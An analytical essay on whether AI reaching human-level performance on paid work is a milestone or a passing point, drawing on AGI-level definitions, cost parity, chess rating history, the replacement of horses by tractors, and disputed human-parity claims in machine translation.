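# Is human-level performance on economic tasks a milestone for AI or a point it passes through?

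## What it means for AI to reach human level on a work task

Human-level performance is a common yardstick for progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers give a system a task that people do, compare the results, and announce human parity when judges rate its output as good as that of a stated group of people. The announcement matters more for paid work, because many forecasters, economists and AI companies expect jobs, growth or the pace of research to change around the time a machine can do what a worker does. Others expect little to happen at that point, and expect the important changes to come earlier, later, or when AI is clearly better or cheaper than people.

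Deciding whether human-level performance is a milestone or a point AI passes through requires knowing when AI reaches it, and the term "human level" is too vague to give a date. Suppose an AI system drafts price quotes for a joinery firm's fitted kitchens, which involves reading the drawings, listing the materials, estimating the hours, adding a margin and writing up the quote. To say when the system reached human level, one must first specify which human it is compared with; whether the comparison is of quality, speed or total cost; whether the unit is the quote, the project or the whole job; and whether the human may also use AI.

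### Four choices that set the date

Start with the human. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, all of them at the laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a ladder for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Applied to kitchen quotes, it looks like this:

| Level | Threshold | Among 100 working estimators, the AI's quotes beat |
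|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | few or none |
| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | about 50 |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile | about 90 |
| 4 Virtuoso | 99th percentile | about 99 |
| 5 Superhuman | better than every human | all 100, and anyone else alive |

A company could fairly describe a system at any of levels 2 to 4 as "human level" in a press release. The human range runs from a beginner, or a typical person, to the best person alive, and a system may take weeks or decades to cross it. Morris and colleagues noted this ambiguity when they sorted other people's definitions. Most fit the Competent level, but OpenAI's, which requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits Virtuoso better.

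The percentiles also depend on who is in the sample. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes measuring the human baseline, the performance a system has to match, on a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AGI at roughly the median of today's humans and treats that as equivalent to "Competent". The two standards differ for a task like pricing a kitchen, which the median adult has never done. A system could beat nine in ten adults in the general sample and still do worse than every professional estimator. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is an author of all three papers. A fourth paper, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), uses "a well-educated adult"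 as its standard.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in skill, schooling and access to tools. This is a serious problem for claims about general intelligence, but for a single task, testers can mostly address it by saying whom they recruited.

The second choice is what to compare. The usual answer is quality, but Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours. Cost matters at least as much. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, complained that people conflate a machine that replicates human thinking at any price with one that does so at the price of a human. She wrote that the first could arrive years before the second and should arguably be much less exciting economically.

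Cost parity is the point at which a machine can produce a finished result to the required standard for the same total cost as a person, including checking and correction. A hypothetical example shows how much checking and correction can matter. Suppose an estimator costs a firm $50 an hour and takes two hours to prepare a quote, for a total of $100. An AI draft costs $1, and a colleague spends half an hour checking it, which costs $25. One draft in five is so bad that the estimator has to start again, which adds an average of $20 per quote. The total is $46, so the machine is well past cost parity. But if the only way to check a quote is to redo the estimate, the total is $101 and the machine has not reached cost parity, no matter how good its drafts are.

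An AI system can match people's work on a task before it can match their price. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively by their account, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs a hundred times as much as a worker would come down to the worker's wage in a little over three years, and one that costs ten times as much would do so in under two. The cost of the checker's half hour does not fall nearly as fast, so for many tasks it will determine when AI matches people on price.

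Third, the answer depends on the unit of work. A quote for a kitchen is a task, the kitchen itself is a project, and the estimator's job also includes site visits, suppliers and angry clients. Errors accumulate over a project. If a project takes ten steps, the AI gets each one right nine times in ten, and nobody catches the mistakes, only about 35 projects in 100 will be free of errors. A job also includes authority. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, give the example of a medical researcher. Whether AI can outperform one depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test of the system can settle. Morris and colleagues noticed a milder version of the problem in DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator. They rated its pictures Expert, but thought its level in ordinary use might be only Competent because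 most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

The last choice, whether the human may use AI, probably has the largest effect on when AI counts as reaching human level. Morris and colleagues leave it open and suggest that it depends on the task, and that the informative comparison for a self-driving car is with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is who would otherwise be driving. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to work under the same conditions, with the same access to external tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose the more demanding comparison when he suggested a test for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. Such a system should run a country, a large company or a big laboratory better than any person can "even with the assistance of AI", as Windows Central reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman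 claims AGI might have already whooshed by*.

If the estimator may use the same AI system, the system alone can match the estimator only when the estimator no longer adds anything. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar definition of superintelligence, in which the system alone does virtually as well as the system plus a large group of humans. They decide against it, partly because the bar could be very high. Instead, they use a fixed human baseline and ask whether the system outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010.

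### Why the first human-level system may already be superhuman

Someone who has fixed all four choices might ask for a machine at least as good as people at every skill the work needs. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from a research group that studies AI forecasting, briefly argues that such a machine would not look human-level at all.

AI progresses unevenly across skills, so it meets the every-skill standard only when it matches people at the last one. By then it has already matched them at the others and has presumably kept improving. Computers passed people at arithmetic generations ago, so an AI that finally learned to judge what a kitchen client will accept would match a human estimator at that and be far faster at the sums. AI Impacts concludes that, in practice, the first human-level system is likely to be superhuman. Genewein and colleagues, with a decade more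 evidence, say the same of AGI, arguing that current models are already superhuman in many respects and mainly lack generality.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, describes each worker, human or machine, by a list of competences, one per productive domain. It calls an AI "supercompetent" if it beats the best human in every domain, and "minimal AGI" if it lies within the convex hull of human capabilities, meaning that some weighted average of real people's profiles would reproduce it. A machine with superhuman arithmetic and poor judgement is neither, because no average of people would match its arithmetic and the best humans have better judgement. Such a machine could become supercompetent without ever having a human-like profile, so AI might never pass through "human level" in this sense.

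The argument is sound, but it shows only that the machine will exceed human ability in some respect. Whether that extra ability is valuable depends on the work. For example, doing sums instantly adds little to a renovation quote if the hard part is guessing how long the old plaster will take to remove. Speed and copying can be valuable even when the machine's estimates are only average, because a firm can run a thousand copies at once, which it could not do by hiring people.

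AI Impacts also considers a looser standard, under which a machine is "human-level" if it is "competitive with a human", meaning that it has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills but is worth as much overall. AI Impacts does not adopt this standard. It notes that companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so a microscope might count as superhuman, and that equal value does not imply the traits that make people care about human-level AI, such as agency or a tendency to drive humans out of work.

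For a single work task whose output a client would otherwise buy from a person, an AI is competitive if an informed buyer would take its version at its price. This standard is also met closer to the time when people's incomes change, and AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before a machine technically qualifies. A standard that requires every human skill can delay the date for years because of a skill that nobody pays for. The strictest version, which AI Impacts uses in its surveys of researchers, requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The drawback of the buyer's standard is that it depends on wages, so the same system may be competitive in Zurich and not in Manila.

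### The milestone view and the transition view

On the milestone view, reaching human level marks a real change in AI's progress, in its effects, or in what people should do about it. Burnell and colleagues hold a broad version of this view, writing that a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans would mark "a historic moment and a philosophical milestone" and open up countless applications. Morris and colleagues are more specific about consequences. They say Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved", and expect job displacement at the Expert level, as machines become able to substitute for labour in one industry after another. The economic reasoning is plausible, because as long as a machine cannot do some necessary part of the work, the firm has to keep a person for that part, and the person's hours limit output. When the machine can do the last part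 as well, that limit disappears. But Morris and colleagues describe several milestones rather than one, since they spread the consequences over several levels and make it a principle to focus on the path rather than a single endpoint.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the transition view, that human level is one point on a continuing curve and the important changes lie elsewhere. They give three reasons. First, AI affects the economy only as firms adopt it, and adoption requires new products, training, reorganisation and law, which took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Second, workers move to tasks that machines have not yet taken over, which makes humans "a moving target". Third, an AI system's capabilities do not determine its power, because people decide how much autonomy to give it. On this view, nobody can act on a company's announcement that it has built AGI.

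Genewein and colleagues reject the idea of a single step for nearly the opposite reason. They think AI progress might continue to accelerate well past human level, and that it may be better described as a series of transformations than as one. So the transition view has a slow version and a fast one, and evidence for one doesn't support the other. Altman said that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and did not change the world that much, though he added that it will in the long term. His remark fits either version, but it should not count for much, given Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI.

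The milestone view and the slow transition view differ mainly on how much an employer has to change before using AI. If AI can take over a worker's duties as they stand, decades of reorganisation are unnecessary and reaching human level could matter within months. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of such drop-in replacements. They accept that AI that improves AI could produce unbounded speedups and that the world needs early warning of it, but they deny that definitions of AGI would provide that warning.

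Part of the disagreement comes from using "milestone" in two senses. It can mean a fixed mark that shows how far AI has come, or a point that causes change when AI reaches it. Toner (2026), a writer on AI policy, draws a similar distinction between two uses of "AGI". Some people use it to predict a phase change and others to say that AI is not near its ceiling, and she asks the first group to name the milestone that triggers the change and explain why it would. A level of performance can be a good measure of progress without causing change when AI reaches it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that models have matched industry experts on GDPval, a test built from samples of professional work, while the economic impact of AI has remained muted.

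Human-level performance is also hard to measure. Steve Newman's *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023) explains that tests tend to overstate AI's abilities because testers replace the real question with one that is easier to grade, such as using the bar exam to assess the ability to practice law, and the substitute turns out to be easier for AI too. Measuring AI on real work avoids this problem but creates a worse one. If researchers track the share of a software project's open requests that AI can handle, AI completes the ones it can and only the ones it can't remain open, so the score stays near zero however good the systems get.

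Three tests help show whether human-level performance on a given task is a milestone or a point AI passes through. The first is whether AI progress speeds up once AI reaches that level. For most tasks there is no reason it should, because an AI that learns to price kitchens as well as a joiner does not get better at anything else as a result. AI research is the obvious exception, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) singles out parity with human research labour as the point to watch.

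The second test is whether trends in wages, employment, prices or output change when AI reaches human parity, before then, or later. If they change at cost parity instead, that would support the idea that thresholds matter, but count against human parity as the important one.

The third question is whether AI reaching human level on a task should change anyone's decisions. It might change whom a firm hires next month. It might also matter to the parties to a contract that names human-level performance as a threshold, because the contract can give that threshold consequences even if nothing else changes there. For slower decisions it comes too late, so someone considering a four-year apprenticeship as an estimator has to rely on a forecast.

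## Horses, chess players and the machines that overtook them

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues in his essay *Horses* (December 2025) that machines improve steadily but overtake their rivals suddenly. If he is right, human parity is a milestone in the sense that nearly all of the change comes in the few years around it, after years of progress with little effect. He gives three examples.

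Engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries. This made no difference to horses for the first 120 years, but between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win nine games in ten against a computer, and a decade later could expect to lose nine in ten. The third example is Jones's own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Anthropic's model Claude began to answer some of them that December. Six months later, 80% of the questions had stopped coming to Jones, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month.

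The example from Jones's job is the closest to ordinary paid work and the hardest to check. He does not compare the quality of Claude's answers with his own, and the steady trend he presents alongside the example is spending on data centres, which does not measure skill. Most of the 30,000 questions were also new ones that colleagues evidently would never have bothered a person with, so price and convenience may have mattered as much as quality (Jones puts Claude's cost at about a thousandth of his). Horses and chess are better tests because they have long public records.

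### How fast a machine overtakes one player

The Elo system predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings. It counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and a player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating lead, negative for the weaker side. Here is what the formula implies for a machine that gains 50 points a year on a human whose rating stays the same:

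| Machine's rating lead | Machine's expected score | Years before or after drawing level |
|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1% | 16 before |
| −382 | 10% | 7.6 before |
| −200 | 24% | 4 before |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| +200 | 76% | 4 after |
| +382 | 90% | 7.6 after |
| +800 | 99% | 16 after |

The curve is flat, then steep, then flat again. In *step changes from steady progress*, Zhao concludes from Jones's examples that someone who watches only the results sees almost no change while the machine is far behind, mistakes the gap for a wide safety margin, and assumes that closing it will take as long as the progress so far.

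Jones is right about the overall pattern, but his numbers are inconsistent. Raising an expected score from 10% to 90% takes 763 rating points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. In his ten years, a machine that starts at 10% would reach only 66%. Reaching 90% in that time would take 76 points a year. If some games are drawn, the machine would have to improve even faster to win nine in ten, because draws also count towards its expected score.

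The figure of 50 points a year is about right. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984 by playing them against one another. The best program was rated 1631 that year, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and 3558 by July 2020, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), an average gain of 54 points a year. The only jump that stands out came in 2008, when ratings made four years' worth of normal progress in one, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Part of that jump came from faster computers, which the association introduced at about the same time as a strong new program.

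The dates are a bigger problem for Jones. The best program on the Swedish list reached 2902 in 2006, when the highest rating any person had ever held was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Counting back at 50 points a year gives a program of about 2600 in 2000. Kasparov at his peak would have expected to score about 80% against it, and an ordinary grandmaster with a rating of 2500 only 36%. No human grandmaster was winning nine games in ten against the best programs by then. (Programs earn these ratings against each other, so the comparison with human ratings is rough, though hardly rough enough to rescue the claim.)

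IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. AI Impacts' history of chess AI treats the match as the point at which chess programs became superhuman. Its page on the human range gives 2006 instead, because winning a match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The later date is safer for a claim about playing strength, since two equal players would often produce a 3½–2½ result over six games, and Deep Blue ran on special hardware that nobody else had. Using a rating list instead of a famous match moves the date of human parity by nine years, even though chess strength can be measured about as well as performance in any domain.

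Matches between top players and the best machines give a third estimate of how long the crossing took. Kasparov beat Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, 2–0 in 1989. He beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, lost the rematch, and drew two matches against commercial programs in 2003. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the world's ten best players, by 5½ to ½. The best machines thus went from losing every game to winning over 90% of the points in sixteen years. The matches were short and the opponents differed, so the close agreement with the formula's 15 years is partly luck.

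Chess programs kept improving at a similar pace after they caught up with human players. The best program gained about 58 rating points a year from 1984 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020.

Whether that line shows steady progress depends on the scale. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) recounts how its author had used the straight Elo line to argue that exponential growth in computing speed and algorithms can yield much slower growth in performance. Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo means exponential growth in quality. The Elo formula is consistent with both views: each 400 points multiply a player's odds by ten, so a gain of 50 points a year multiplies them by about 1.33 annually. On either scale, the line crosses human level in the same year.

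### How long machines took to pass everyone

Jones compares the machine with a single rival of fixed strength, but people vary widely in strength. A chess beginner has a rating of around 800, an average player about 1500, and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, reached 2882. A machine that gains 50 points a year needs 15 years to overtake any one of them decisively, but about 42 to get from the beginner's rating to Carlsen's. The top program of 1984 was better than the average player, 22 years before any program had a higher rating than Kasparov.

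AI Impacts has measured this longer crossing, of the whole human range, for several tasks:

| Task | AI at beginner's level | AI at or near the best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

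Most of the starting dates are uncertain. The 1957 date for chess comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. Part of the evidence that an early draughts program could beat beginners is that its public demonstration raised IBM's share price, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* reports. Some of the end dates need care too. The draughts program Chinook became champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill; it never beat him. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, counts AlphaStar's 5–0 win over a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. That is a high professional level but not superhuman, and AlphaStar looks weaker if it is limited to the speed at which human hands can issue commands.

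*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the point when programs overtook the best human player to 2017. In May of that year, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match, which is too short to prove much. In October its maker, DeepMind, announced a version that won 89 games out of 100 against the May version. If the May version would have won even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new version was better than he was. By the Elo formula, an 89% win rate means a lead of about 363 points. At the rate chess programs improved, that gain would have taken seven years, but DeepMind made it in months. A program may do better against its own predecessor than against people, but even if the real gain was half as large, Go programs improved far faster in those months than chess programs ever did.

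Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they deal only with other people. They put the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. In his view, the two are at almost the same point on a scale that runs from mice through chimpanzees to whatever is physically possible. Their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, with at most some "engine tweaks" in Einstein's.

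This is a claim about brain design, not about dates, but many readers took a forecast from it. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the reasoning. If the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial next to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, then AI that improves at a steady pace should go from below the least intelligent human to above the most intelligent very quickly. There would be no long period of AI that is "employable but cognitively limited", a phrase from AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, which rejects the argument. According to *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, the dispute matters because the width of the human range determines the time between AI that is useful enough to affect the economy and AI that is capable enough to threaten human survival.

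On four of the five tasks in the table, machines spent decades within the human range, which counts against the forecast because a narrow range should take less time to cross. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds evidence that human performance varies widely. One study of science laboratories in the 1950s found that the most productive researchers produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, and in one Putnam mathematics competition a third of the entrants scored zero while at least one scored 100. The paper also argues against inferring from the similarity of human brains that it is easy to improve on one. Removing a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Similarly, small differences between brains can produce large differences in performance without showing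 how hard it is to build a better brain.

ImageNet is the case that fits Yudkowsky's view. The task is to name the object in a photograph, with five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a test of five untrained people, whose median error rate was 19%. The best program had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015, when it passed a trained human annotator at 5.1%. But the top of this human range is one person who practised on a few hundred pictures, and nobody does the task for a living. Chess has had professionals, coaches and prodigies for generations, and their effort has raised the top of its human range. This explains part of the difference between 3 years for ImageNet and 49 for chess. Comparing programs only with people who had trained seriously would shorten the crossing times for chess and Go as well.

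AI was slow to cross the human range in the one task here that people do for a living, even though it was compared only with trained professionals. The task is diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from images of the back of the eye. According to Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, doctors on average catch 82% of cases and correctly clear 95% of healthy eyes. The first algorithm, in 1996, caught 88% and cleared 84%. For the next twenty years new systems mostly traded one kind of error for the other; one in 2013 caught 97% of cases but cleared only 59% of healthy eyes. Then in 2016 a Google system caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, about level with the eight doctors in its test. Johnson puts the time from just below expert level to slightly above it at around ten years, but the dates given are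 twenty years apart. Either way, AI spent longer near expert level here than it took to cross the whole human range on ImageNet.

Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like the village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that the stretch so far amounted to less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI arguably reached the village-idiot level only with OpenAI's models of 2024. His point is fair for today's general-purpose systems, which no game closely resembles. AI Impacts, whose examples are mostly board games, similarly allows that AI could cross the human range much faster if it came to improve itself.

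### Why chess players outlasted their defeat

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a new form of the game he called advanced chess. Each player could consult a chess program on a computer beside the board. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The programs helped both men avoid tactical errors, and tactics had been a good part of Kasparov's advantage.

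The best-known result came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Kasparov described it in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*. Teams of a human and a machine beat the strongest machines playing alone, including Hydra. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three ordinary computers and were very good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine further. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better method.

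People could still add something because they and the programs made different mistakes. Programs of that period calculated short sequences of moves almost perfectly but misjudged slow plans and blocked positions, where the consequences lay beyond the depth they could search. A person who noticed such a misjudgment could overrule the program. As programs improved, these misjudgments became rare, and overruling the program was more and more often a mistake.

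Nobody rates teams of humans and programs as systematically as the Swedish association rates programs, so it is hard to say when humans stopped contributing, but it was probably some time in the 2010s. The clearest evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. Nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw. If human judgement still added much to a modern program, players with better judgement would win more often.

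There are two dates for human parity in chess. Programs passed the best unaided humans in about 2006, and passed humans working with programs perhaps five to ten years later. Between those dates, a firm that sold chess analysis would have been wrong to dismiss its analysts just because programs had higher ratings. After the second date, it would have had little reason to keep them, at least for choosing moves.

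Professional players kept their jobs anyway. The psychologist Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that a phone can now play at grandmaster level. Chess has still gained players and viewers since machines overtook the best humans. Spectators pay to watch two people compete under pressure, and a program's better moves are no substitute for that. Tournaments protect this contest by banning programs from the hall. Few occupations are like this. A homeowner who wants a fitted kitchen, for example, isn't paying to watch a person work out the price.

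Chess programs also made the players better. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and describe AI as having arguably enhanced human performance instead of supplanting it. Carlsen has called the program AlphaZero his "hero", and AI Impacts suspects that his record rating is higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from. The human baseline therefore rose after machines passed it, but by far too little to keep up. Carlsen's record is 31 points above Kasparov's, a gain equal to about seven months of machine progress.

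### Horses, mules and tractors

Jones's horses disappeared more slowly than he says. The US Department of Agriculture's counts for farms, where most of the country's working animals were, look roughly like this:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 26 million | 0.2 million |
| 1930 | 19 million | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 14 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 8 million | 3.4 million |
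| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The number fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950, and by nearly 90% over the forty years from 1920 to 1960. The decline was fairly steady, at 5 to 7 million animals a decade. The decision to give up horses may have spread faster than these figures suggest, because a horse can work for about fifteen years and many owners did not replace the ones that grew old.

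For most of the nineteenth century, engines created work for horses. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled the goods to and from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew from fewer than 5 million in 1840 to more than 20 million in 1900. Anyone extrapolating from the first seventy years of the railway would have expected demand for horses to keep growing.

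Horses did lose one job suddenly. In the late 1880s they and mules pulled most American streetcars, and by 1902 nearly all the lines were electric. There were few streetcar companies, their routes were much alike, and an electric motor that suited one line suited most of the others, so they all switched at about the same time. Farms varied much more. A wheat farm on the Plains had huge flat fields and few workers, while a cotton farm in the South had small plots, cheap labour and a crop that people still picked by hand. A tractor was worth buying on the wheat farm decades before it was on the cotton farm. Chess players also varied widely, and machines took about 15 years to defeat any one player but 49 to defeat them all. Change is abrupt only when the rivals or buyers differ little compared with how fast the machine improves.

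*Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), by the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, describes a long stage in the tractor's spread when farmers kept both tractors and horses. Early tractors could plough, and could drive a threshing machine by a belt, but they were too heavy and clumsy to weed between rows of growing corn, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses for weeding and had to feed them all year. International Harvester's Farmall, introduced in the mid-1920s, was narrow and high enough to work between the rows, and rubber tyres and hydraulic lifts followed in the 1930s. The tractor therefore matched the horse at different times for different tasks, and farmers could give up their horses only when it had matched them at the last one. Olmstead and Rhode also found that having a larger farm made farmers more likely to buy a tractor, and that owning a tractor encouraged them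 to take on more land.

*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, 2014) explains the slow adoption of tractors without assuming, as people often do, that people and institutions are slow to change. In its model, ignorance, habit and lack of credit hold no one back. Farmers buy tractors exactly when doing so is profitable, given the tractors' price and quality, the cost of horses and the wage of farm workers. The wage matters because horses need much more labour, both to drive them and to look after them. Farm wages collapsed in the Depression, which kept horses competitive, and rose steeply in the 1940s, when tractors had also become much better. Given these changes in wages and tractor quality, the model's farmers adopt tractors about as slowly as real farmers did. The important threshold was therefore cost parity, which shifted with wages as well as with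 improvements in the tractor.

This weakens the argument for the slow transition view that Narayanan and Kapoor base on how slowly earlier technologies spread. If the tractor took decades mainly because it was not worth buying until it was cheap and good enough, its history gives no reason to expect a delay for a machine that gets cheaper and better much faster. The tractor's history does suggest that AI will spread late to workplaces where labour is cheap, or where one awkward task still needs a person.

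The analogy is weakest on what happens to the loser. A horse had no savings, could not retrain or move to another industry, and could not choose whether to breed. When its work was worth less than its feed, the owner sold it or stopped breeding it. Tractors also displaced people. Employment on US farms fell from about 13 million in 1920 to about 7 million in 1960, but most of those who left, or their children, found work in towns. Many suffered badly on the way, especially sharecroppers whose landlords evicted them once a tractor could do the ploughing. But unlike horses, they could drive a truck or work in a factory, they could vote, and some owned the land that the tractors worked.

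Changing jobs helps only while people can do some jobs better or more cheaply than machines, and an AI that could do every job would remove that option. Its effect on wages would depend on assumptions that can't be tested by looking at how tractors replaced horses. People who own assets would still be in a different position from horses, which can't own anything.

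## Translators and radiologists after claims of human parity

In November 2017, a group at Stanford University claimed that its program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than radiologists do. Four months later, Microsoft claimed human parity with professional translators in translating Chinese news. Both tasks are central to a skilled occupation, which makes them closer to ordinary work than chess or ploughing. The two occupations have since diverged. Demand for translators was already weakening when Microsoft made its claim, while hospitals have raised radiologists' pay and still struggle to find enough of them.

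### How Microsoft tested its translations

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines human parity statistically. A machine is at parity if its scores on a set of texts do not differ significantly from those of human translations of the same texts.

The texts were news stories from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest for translation systems. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers slipped in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters, and collected at least 1,827 ratings for each system or human version. The main results were:

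| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Human translation from scratch, commissioned by Microsoft | 68.5 |
| Google Translate's output, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The half-point difference between the top two was not significant, so the system met the definition. But the result depended heavily on which human translation Microsoft chose as the baseline. The system scored almost seven points higher than WMT's own human translation, so Microsoft could have used that one and claimed superhuman performance. The winning system also combined nine models and was not for sale, and the service Microsoft's customers had scored 13 points lower.

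Another weakness of defining parity as "no significant difference" is that a small or noisy test makes parity easier to reach. Ratings out of 100 are noisy. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators scored the same translations, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. Microsoft collected enough ratings to average out much of this noise, but more ratings don't help if raters cannot see the errors that matter.

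Two groups soon showed that this had happened. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators and showed them Microsoft's machine translation next to the human one, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. Some raters saw the Chinese and chose the more accurate version. Others saw only the English and chose the better-written one. Leaving out ties, they chose as follows:

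| Comparison | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Writing, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Writing, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

Only the first row, which is closest to Microsoft's test, shows no significant difference. Raters who see only single sentences miss inconsistencies between them. In one article about an app for getting badly parked cars moved, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translated each sentence separately and gave the app three different names, each of which looked acceptable by itself.

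Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the "Chinese" sentences Microsoft's system translated had first been written in English. WMT's translators had put them into Chinese, and the system was translating them back. This was a problem because translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose. The sentences originally written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary, by about 13% on a standard measure.

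Toral and colleagues had five bilingual people rank the translations in context, then converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which, like Elo, calculates ratings from head-to-head results. On text first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and the machine 1.20, a significant difference. On text first written in English, the machine scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

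The results also depended on the raters' expertise. For text originally written in Chinese, two professional translators scored the human translation above the machine translation, 2.25 to 1.20. Three bilingual researchers without translation training also scored it higher, but their smaller gap, 1.32 to 0.94, was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often than the researchers did.

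So Microsoft's claim was premature, but not wildly so. Even when professionals saw whole articles, they preferred the machine's version for accuracy in 37% of comparisons, with ties counted in the total. Hassan and colleagues had also said that their result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

### When machine translation did catch up

WMT has since adopted most of what the critics asked for. Its 2025 contest used texts first written in the source language, gave systems whole documents, and had professional annotators mark the errors (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organizers also picked news stories, speech and social media posts that they expected to be hard for machines to translate.

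Even so, the machines did better than in 2018. For each language pair, Kocmi and colleagues grouped the translations into clusters by rating. The top cluster held the best translation and any others whose ratings were not reliably worse. The human translation made the top cluster in only 6 of 15 language pairs. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. The top systems still had trouble with non-standard language, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

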